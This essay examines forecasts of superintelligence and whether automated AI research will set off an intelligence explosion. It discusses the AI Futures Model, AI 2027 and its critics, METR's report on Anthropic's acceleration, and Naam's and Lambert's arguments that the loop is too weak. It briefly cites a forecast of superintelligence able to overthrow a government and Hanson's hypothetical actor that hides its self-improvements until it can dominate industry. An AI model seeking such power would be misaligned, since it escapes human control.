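# How to weigh forecasts of transformative AI when the route to superintelligence is disputed

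## What is being forecast and which mechanism is disputed

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasters also give a date for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The two need not arrive together, because AI well short of superintelligence could transform an economy if enough firms used it, and a superintelligence confined to a few data centres might take some time to have a large effect on society.

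The earliest dates forecast for superintelligence mostly depend on one mechanism, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, possibly a couple of months. Automated research would then produce so much progress in a single year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. Two months earlier, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) had doubted this step in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*.

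A reader who finds Naam half convincing has to decide how far to move the date. Throwing out 2030 altogether seems too much, since AI would presumably keep improving without the loop, but leaving it unchanged would ignore the doubt. Patel's earlier forecast gives a rough idea of how much the loop could matter to the date. He writes that at the start of 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and that thinking about automated AI research was a large part of what changed his forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collects other forecasts that were revised following a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR, along with the views of many people who remained sceptical.

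### Dates, distributions and takeoff

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level ability at AI research to superintelligence, and people mostly argue about how long it will last. Forecasters can easily agree on a timeline and still disagree widely about takeoff.

Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2030, and both think getting from there to superintelligence would take thirty years at the 2026 pace of progress. One thinks automated research will go ten times as fast and so expects superintelligence in 2033. The other thinks the extra research effort will only just offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and so expects it in 2060. In a survey that asked only when human-level AI would arrive, they would give the same answer.

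A single year also poorly summarizes what either of them believes. The median of a timeline is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. The tails are the smaller probabilities that it arrives much earlier or much later. The late tail tends to be longer because the milestone can't arrive before the forecast is made, but it could take very long or never arrive.

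In late November 2026, Patel hosted a conversation between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The thirteen-year gap between these dates is a poor measure of their disagreement, because the milestones differ and a median hides most of each view. The gap looks smaller on a question they both answered, about a feedback loop in which AI systems, working with a fixed pool of computing power, make something like ten years of progress in six months. Erdil, who described the loop, gave it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Patel reports that the two agreed this was not a huge difference.

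Erdil called his lower credence in this loop the main difference between him and Kokotajlo. His timeline therefore has a substantial early tail, made up largely of scenarios in which the loop works, well before his 2040 median. Proof that the loop could not work would remove that tail but probably not move his median very much, whereas it would remove the middle of Kokotajlo's distribution.

### The loop, from Good's machine to automated AI research

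The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense and, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and "ask it to design a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to advance faster from that point than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

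Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument more rigorous. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

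The definition supports only the first step of the argument. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it can design a better machine. That successor then has to improve on a machine's work rather than a human's, and the definition doesn't establish how much better the next design will be or how long it will take. An explosion needs many such steps, each large enough and quick enough to make the next one quicker. The word "unquestionably" assumes that these later steps will happen, which doesn't follow from the definition.

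Good also thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). None did, which counts against Good as a forecaster of dates. But it is little evidence about the loop, since no machine had reached the point where the loop was supposed to begin.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a debate on a blog, mainly about whether the steps of self-improvement would keep coming. It was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate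 most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but Hanson argued that favourable runs of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted only three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson thought a few key insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

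Yudkowsky attributed much of the difference to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a project's output becomes an input to the same project. Engelbart's tools fed back into his team's work only loosely, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves the system doing the redesigning. Yudkowsky also saw nothing special about the human level of intelligence. He argued that human thinking has many visible flaws and that an AI could surpass humans just by correcting them. Hanson replied that spotting these flaws does not show anyone how to build a mind, just as noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone how to make a car.

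They also had different speeds in mind. Hanson took the claim to be that one AI could go from unimportant to dominating the world in about a week, which he estimated would require its capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A loop that did this would have to be "real strong, much stronger than contrary muting effects". Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the critical point, and that a foom lasting two years would still be fast enough for his argument. Refuting the one-week version therefore doesn't refute the two-year version, and the two hardly differ for a forecast measured in years. In *New report* (2013), Yudkowsky named the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

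The current version, described by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, starts with the research departments of today's AI companies rather than a lone machine. AI systems take on a growing share of the tasks there and do them faster and better than people can, which has the same effect as hiring more and better researchers. This larger workforce produces better AI systems, which the company then puts to work too. If the cycle becomes strong enough to compress years of advances into months or less, Chan and colleagues call it an intelligence explosion.

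These forecasts focus on software, meaning data, algorithms, code and the running of research. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Better hardware could strengthen this feedback loop, but the fast version of the loop has to work on roughly the computers that already exist.

Those computers could do the work of a very large research staff. AI models produce text in small chunks called tokens, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would equal the daily work of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing a factor of ten either way. Frontier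 companies employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert-level research ability would cost no more to run than current ones, and it counts working days without measuring how useful they are. Twenty million AI researchers would be worth much less than their number implies if they had the same ideas and had to wait for the same computers to test them.

### Four doubts about the loop

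Critics of the self-improvement loop often make several objections that seem like one. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the outlook they are attacking into three claims: self-improvement is imminent, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will be transformed soon after that. A person can accept any of these claims and still doubt the next. There are slightly more kinds of doubt than claims, because a self-improvement loop can fall short in more than one way.

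The loop in which AI systems improve AI may never start. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that recent gains have come largely in tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward success. Choosing a research direction is a different kind of task. He describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from researchers' unpublished conference papers and the researchers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but stuck with approaches that had plainly failed. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that AI research also has plenty of checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Salvaggio and Patel can both be right for a while, because the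 experiment is decent evidence that agents in 2026 could not run a research programme alone but only weak evidence about agents in 2029.

A halfway outcome is also possible, in which AI does most of the work and people still choose the direction. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic judged something like this the most likely of its three scenarios, with AI-aided engineering continuing to accelerate while humans keep control of model research. Doubt about whether recursive self-improvement will start pushes back the forecast date of fully automated AI research and every later date that depends on it.

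A loop that does start may fade. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes an essay in which Naam argues that diminishing returns make each increase in AI capability produce a smaller speed-up than the last. Economists use a single number, r, for the returns to research effort. Under full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Nobody in this dispute thinks r stays above 1 forever. Chan and colleagues write that physical limits must eventually push it below 1, and the loop Erdil described also fizzles out after many orders of magnitude. They disagree about how much progress comes first. Someone who doubts that the loop will last long enough can keep the same date for automated AI research and lower the probability that takeoff reaches superintelligence in one run.

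The feedback loop could also keep going but run slowly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot head for infinity at a finite date unless the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential without this. On central estimates of r, and with no other bottleneck, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. They also note that large training runs can take three months or more. Only five such runs fit end to end into 17 months, so reaching that speed would require either a very large gain from each generation or improving models without retraining them from scratch, which companies already do to some extent. If the loop is slow, takeoff would take longer, superintelligence would arrive later relative to automated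 research, and everyone else would have more warning.

The remaining doubt is about what a superintelligence could do outside a computer, assuming one is built. An editor's note at the end of Good's 1962 essay raised part of this doubt by suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway. Chan and colleagues accept that generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, adds that self-improving AI would still need data centres, and thinks the date of self-sufficient AI depends on humanoid robots. These limits would delay the transformation that forecasters expect from superintelligence, but not superintelligence itself, and physical limits would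 slow factories and drug trials much more than cyberattacks.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments dispute the speed and scale of progress but not its direction. People who accept this still disagree about the forecast. Patel and Kokotajlo base their dates on the loop and think others should do the same. Naam thinks the loop is too weak to support those dates, as do the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude from spending data that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. A third view is that the date depends less on the loop than either camp supposes, because more computing power and ordinary human research would keep improving AI without it.

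## Forecasts that rest on the self-improvement loop

Forecasters who base their dates on the loop have to show that AI will soon do AI research about as well as people do, and that the research will then go much faster. Patel argues for this mostly from what has happened in mathematics. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, has turned the argument into a quantitative model and publicly revised it several times, so anyone can check which evidence changed the dates.

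### Mathematics as a preview of AI research

In 2023, Patel recalls, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The progress was uneven. Patel quotes Toby Ord's remark that AI was starting to automate proofs while showing very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel draws the opposite lesson from the same fact, since AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

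He also thinks AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want to understand, so inventing topology matters more to them than settling a long list of conjectures. AI companies want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they can measure whether a method works without knowing why. Answering thousands of small, well-defined questions would therefore be worth much more to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

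Patel's example is the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Others had already worked out that attention, its main ingredient, helped to train networks in parallel and to pass information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have combined these ideas two years earlier. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, a very persistent system with a working knowledge of every neighbouring field should find a lot of them.

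This would make AI good at AI research, which is far from being good at everything. Patel grants that current AI is worse than people at almost every job, and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, and he expects automated research to compress that much progress into one year. One objection is that general ability needs data from outside AI research. Patel answers with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. In pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine learning researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text, which requires no expertise in other fields.

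The study is good evidence about pre-training, but it doesn't show whether a skill like video editing needs data collected from video editors. Mathematics is also an imperfect comparison, because a computer can check a proof for almost nothing, while checking an idea about training requires an experiment on expensive chips. How much research speeds up therefore depends heavily on how well the AI chooses what to test.

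### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

That choice is central to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which uses the term "research taste" for the ability to set research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The model tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that learns to train an equally good AI with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute without buying more chips.

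The simulation starts from projections of a leading company's computing power and research staff. It adds the work that AI systems do and calculates how much better the software gets as a result, with each gain harder to find than the last. It then uses the resulting effective compute to estimate how capable the next AI systems will be. Those systems then do more of the work. The simulation runs many times, drawing the uncertain parameters from ranges.

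The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecast estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR has measured past horizons, but nobody has measured what horizon amounts to full automation of coding. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

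The forecast also depends on whether horizons keep doubling at a steady pace or ever faster. The forecasters prefer the faster curve, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches one. This shows that steady doubling has to end at some point, but not when. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to steady doubling delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

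The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher and which makes the human staff unnecessary. Automated coding speeds this stage up, but by less and less, because the project soon writes experiments faster than its chips can run them. The length of the stage then depends on how good AI research taste is when coding becomes automatic and how quickly it improves. Neither had a long record of measurements in 2025. Eli Lifland, who built the model with Kokotajlo and others, worked with them to estimate the rate of improvement from how fast AI had passed through the human range in other skills. They also needed to know how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one, which Lifland first put at 3.7 times and later at 4.

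The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. It passes through Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors call their conversion of research skill into general ability very rough, and they have no past cases of fully automated research to check this stage against.

Whether the third stage explodes depends mostly on two numbers. Let *m* be the doublings of research taste that come with each doubling of effective compute, and *β* the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If taste is the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

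*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1).

When *m* is larger than *β*, *b* is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, which is called a taste-only singularity. In Lifland's median case, *β* is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, which makes *b* about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to returns to research effort, *r*, of about 0.79, below the threshold of 1. So in the central case of the best-known model of an intelligence explosion, better research taste alone does not keep the explosion going.

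Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *b* at 0.7, roughly the median in the group's earlier model, five doublings take 17 months and make research 32 times as fast. With *b* at 1.2, they take 45 months. In Lifland's version of the model, *b* was below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Many of the other runs still reached superintelligence because the company kept adding computing power. The median run took about five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence.

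### How the model carries doubt

A reader who thinks the loop will probably fade can set *m* or *β* to values a sceptic finds plausible on the group's website and see how the forecast changes. This makes more sense than discounting the model's dates, which would count the same doubt twice because the loop in research taste already fades in most of the simulations.

However, the ranges cover only the doubts that the forecasters thought of, so they adjusted the results by hand to account for others. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. But he made his takeoff forecast faster, raising the chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model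 left out automated chip design and wider economic automation. Kokotajlo did not trust the model very much on timelines, and trusted it even less on takeoff.

One of the unknown mistakes turned up eight months later. In the model, a company benefited from each software improvement immediately, although in practice it usually has to train a new AI first. When the AI Futures Project added the training runs in August 2026, the modeled takeoff became somewhat slower. Varying *m* or *β* could not have revealed the mistake, because the model had no parameter for this delay. Brendan Halstead, another author, responded by assuming a 25% chance that other hidden delays would make takeoff last at least six months.

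### AI 2027 and titotal's criticism

The model replaced a cruder one that the group had built to support its best-known forecast. That forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional company that automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

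The supporting forecast was for a superhuman coder, a stronger version of the Automated Coder that is much faster and much cheaper than a company's best programmers. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, criticized the forecast in detail. Much of the criticism was about the curve used to project the time horizon. In the faster-than-exponential version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Titotal argued that the authors had little evidence for this shape and that the early dates came much more from the shape than from any measurement of current AI.

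The arithmetic supports that. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever it was at the start. An AI that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches one month of work in 28 months. One that starts at one second, a horizon 900 times shorter, reaches it in 39 months. With steady doubling, the two would take 42 and 86 months. Under the shrinking doubling times, a 900-fold difference in the starting horizon changes the forecast by only 11 months, so the forecast depends little on what today's AI can do.

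Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and promised to fix most of the mistakes. They said the criticism did not overturn their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. This seems right, because titotal had shown that the curve lacked support, not that progress would be slow, and with steady doubling the same model gave a date of September 2028. But "a serious possibility" is a much weaker claim than a median forecast, and a reader could have believed it without the model.

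The new model kept the preference for a faster-than-exponential curve, and its date for the Automated Coder still depends heavily on how sharply the curve bends. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project counted this dependence among the huge weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons. It added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The project now gives uplift the most weight.

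The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the threshold matters far less than it did with time horizons. The doubling time matters more, and shortening it to 3.5 months moves the date to November 2027. With a five-month doubling time but a present uplift of only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as about the lowest plausible value, the date would be 2030.

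The forecast therefore now depends most on a number that comes largely from self-reports by Anthropic's employees, rather than on the shape of a curve. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If they exaggerated to the same degree each time, the estimated growth rate would be little affected, but if they exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic about the tools, it would be too high. The comparison is also rough because the first of the two surveys covered only 30 heavy users.

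Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and this made him slightly more confident. Their agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between three separate teams would. The methods share the same projections of computing power, and the same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

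### What moved the dates

The biggest change to the model itself came in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, it moved the forecast for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years to a smaller effect from AI research automation before that milestone, and about one to including experimental compute, which the old model had ignored. It attributed another year to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and the last to new parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons.

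So about three of the five years concerned the loop, and they came from correcting the model rather than from events in 2025. The old version assumed that if AI permanently doubled the research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The authors had not noticed this assumption, which ignores the diminishing returns that sceptics of the loop emphasize. They also found a bug that exaggerated the early speed-up. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had distrusted the old model and already had a median of 2030.

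In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress in time horizons was on pace compared with a central run of the old model, but a third too slow compared with the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the group now thought it had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

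At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, it got mid-2028 to mid-2030. This calculation applies a pace measured over the scenario's first few months to the whole scenario. Almost everything the group graded came before the loop was supposed to matter, so the grading is decent evidence about when automated research might begin but very little evidence about how fast it would then go. By August the group had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%.

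The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. The revision was based on progress in coding, which comes before the loop. Someone who thought research returns diminish too quickly for an explosion could have accepted all of it and changed only the date at which the loop could begin. The August update moved the dates only slightly, but it added some early evidence on the second stage from an unpublished test by P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

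The November revision was about the loop itself. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

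To turn the new evidence into a date, the forecasters kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of the runs they had first kept.

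Filtering simulations this way is a sound method of updating if the model is roughly right. But when fewer than one run in 25 survives, the answer depends on the extreme ends of ranges that the authors set largely by judgement. Such a low survival rate is also evidence that something in the model is wrong, or that the estimate of 1.7 is too high. The authors looked for the fault in their model but reached no strong conclusion. Besides filtering the runs, they extrapolated two trends. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that researchers reported gave mid-2028.

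Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thinks much of the update came late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. Paul Christiano, whose essay *Takeoff speeds* was a standard argument for a slow takeoff, now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this forecast and Christiano's call for a pause.

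Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier published an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, makes a more specific objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence is about the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step. They expect a lack of data from other fields to hold up AI that is superb at AI research. In the AI Futures Model, that step is another milestone on the same curve, so any sign of faster research automatically brings the forecast date for TED-AI closer. Patel's study of pre-training data is some evidence that the step is easy, but METR's report has no bearing on it. A reader who accepts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 can therefore still think that 35 to 65% is too high for TED-AI before 2028.

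## The argument that the loop is too weak

A forecaster can accept that AI already speeds up AI research and still expect no intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Naam argued that, on the best data then available, the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone cause an explosion. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reached a similar conclusion from the practical difficulty of building language models, but he did not estimate how much stronger the loop would have to be.

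### How far short the loop falls

A loop sustains itself if each improvement in AI enables enough extra research to produce another improvement of the same size. If each round produces less than the last, progress fades unless the company adds more chips, money or people. Suppose an improvement of one unit leads to a further *s* units. The loop sustains itself if *s* is at least 1, so a loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has an *s* between 0.1 and 0.2.

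If one unit of progress leads to *s* more units, those lead to *s*² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *s*) units. The feedback makes total progress 11% larger when *s* is 0.1 and 25% larger when it is 0.2. The effect grows steeply as *s* approaches the runaway threshold of 1. At 0.5 the loop doubles progress, and at 0.9 it multiplies progress by ten, still without running away. So if Naam's estimate is right, it rules out both a runaway and a loop that makes research several times faster before fading.

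The model behind his chart of the loop's strength comes from the Elasticity Institute, a recently formed group of economists. Paradigm's *RSI Simulator* turns the group's paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, into a game. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors explain that the paper works through several simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research. They add that people define "recursive self-improvement" very differently, which has caused a lot of confusion. Models like these show how strong a loop needs to be, but researchers need data to estimate its actual strength.

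Naam compares the pace of progress in *AI 2027* with recent progress as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. He also converts ECI scores into METR's time horizons. He uses data from OpenAI as well, which, in Smith's summary, show that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, and he thinks companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace, because progress gets harder.

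For that last reason, AI could be used throughout a research department without speeding up progress. Willison (2026), discussing a report by OpenAI on its own researchers, writes that coding agents took off there in 2026. If research problems got harder about as quickly as the tools improved, the company's research would have continued at its old pace, and would have slowed down without the tools.

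### From the current loop to a fully automated one

Naam heads the calculation "The Current Feedback Loop Doesn’t Look Strong Enough". The word "current" is important because people still do much of the research, so better AI improves only part of the work. If *w* is AI's weight in research and equals 0.15, making AI 10% more productive raises total research effort by about 1.5%. Under full automation *w* is 1, and research effort rises by the full 10%. In a simple model, the strength of the loop today is *w* times *r*, the returns to research effort.

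Suppose *s* is 0.15. If *w* is also 0.15, then *r* is 1, and automating the rest of the research would bring the loop up to the threshold. If *w* is already 0.5, then *r* is only 0.3, and the loop would stay far too weak even if AI did all the research. The forecast therefore depends less on exactly how weak the loop is than on why it is weak. A loop that is weak because AI does little of the research will get stronger as AI does more, but full automation would not remove diminishing returns.

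The OpenAI data are a problem for Naam because his case for the future has to rest on diminishing returns. If AI can automate only short chunks of research, the loop would be weak today whatever the returns were, so its weakness is little evidence about them. To get the same shortfall under full automation, *r* would have to be between 0.1 and 0.2. In Lifland's median case, *r* is about 0.79, which is also below the threshold but four to eight times those values.

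Another objection, from David Schneider-Joseph, is that the curve fit may use the wrong axes. An index of AI capability has no natural zero or unit, so the estimated returns depend on how the score is interpreted. In an invented example, a company triples its research effort and its best model's score rises from 150 to 165. One way to estimate the returns is to divide the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the increase in effort. If the score is a quantity like weight, the gain is a factor of 1.1 and the returns are about 0.09. But if every 5 points represent a doubling of effective compute, the gain is a factor of 8 and the returns are about 1.9.

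The same data give a loop that is far too weak or one that explodes, and the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. A different conversion from index points to research productivity could easily eliminate a shortfall of 5 to 10 times, or make it worse. Naam's range therefore looks too narrow for the uncertainty in the method, though the conversion he chose may still be right.

### The acceleration reported in November

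METR's November report on Anthropic's doubled pace has since cast some doubt on one of Naam's observations. In a passage Smith quotes, METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Smith points out that METR used Anthropic's own index and unpublished data. The finding is therefore compatible with a flat trend on the public ECI, at least for a while.

If METR is right, the loop is probably stronger than Naam estimated. Lifland and colleagues attributed a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI alone. The loop would need an *s* of about 0.4 to sustain that speed-up, which is two to four times Naam's estimate but less than half the threshold. Even 0.4 may be too high, since a company that has just adopted much better tools can get a temporary burst of progress.

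Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that a doubling of progress understates how much AI speeds up research work. AI doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data, and research has steep diminishing returns, so AI must make the work far more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Linch adds that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast.

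This is a good reason to think AI is very useful to researchers, but it doesn't make the loop stronger. If doubling the pace takes an eightfold increase in research work, doubling it again on the same terms would take another eightfold increase. Linch's steep diminishing returns are also Naam's main premise, and they limit how far the acceleration can go.

Naam says that better data are needed. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and writes, "I could well be next." That record should make anyone wary of a slow forecast. But it mostly covers years in which people did nearly all the research, so it is better evidence that automation will come early than that the loop will be strong once it does.

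### Lambert's friction

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert says a runaway loop requires that AI models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break all three conditions, so that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and he calls this lossy self-improvement. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

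Part of the friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch lets AI agents run experiments directly on chips to lower a model's test loss, which is its error on data kept out of training. Lambert expects this to work well, but says people don't always find a model with a lower loss more useful. In post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, he says over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model at other tasks. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which an agent doesn't have to do to improve one number. He also remembers the excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models, during his doctorate between 2017 and 2022, but AutoML never changed his job.

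Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert says that a researcher gains a lot by going from writing code by hand to running three or four agents, but that few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI models to have the same trouble directing other AI models. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with the same ideas. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

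Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If workers can share 90% of a project but one has to do the other 10% in sequence, adding workers can never make the project more than ten times as fast. A hundred agents would make it 9.2 times as fast. Twenty million, the size of the AI workforce that Chan and colleagues estimated for OpenAI, would raise that only to 10.

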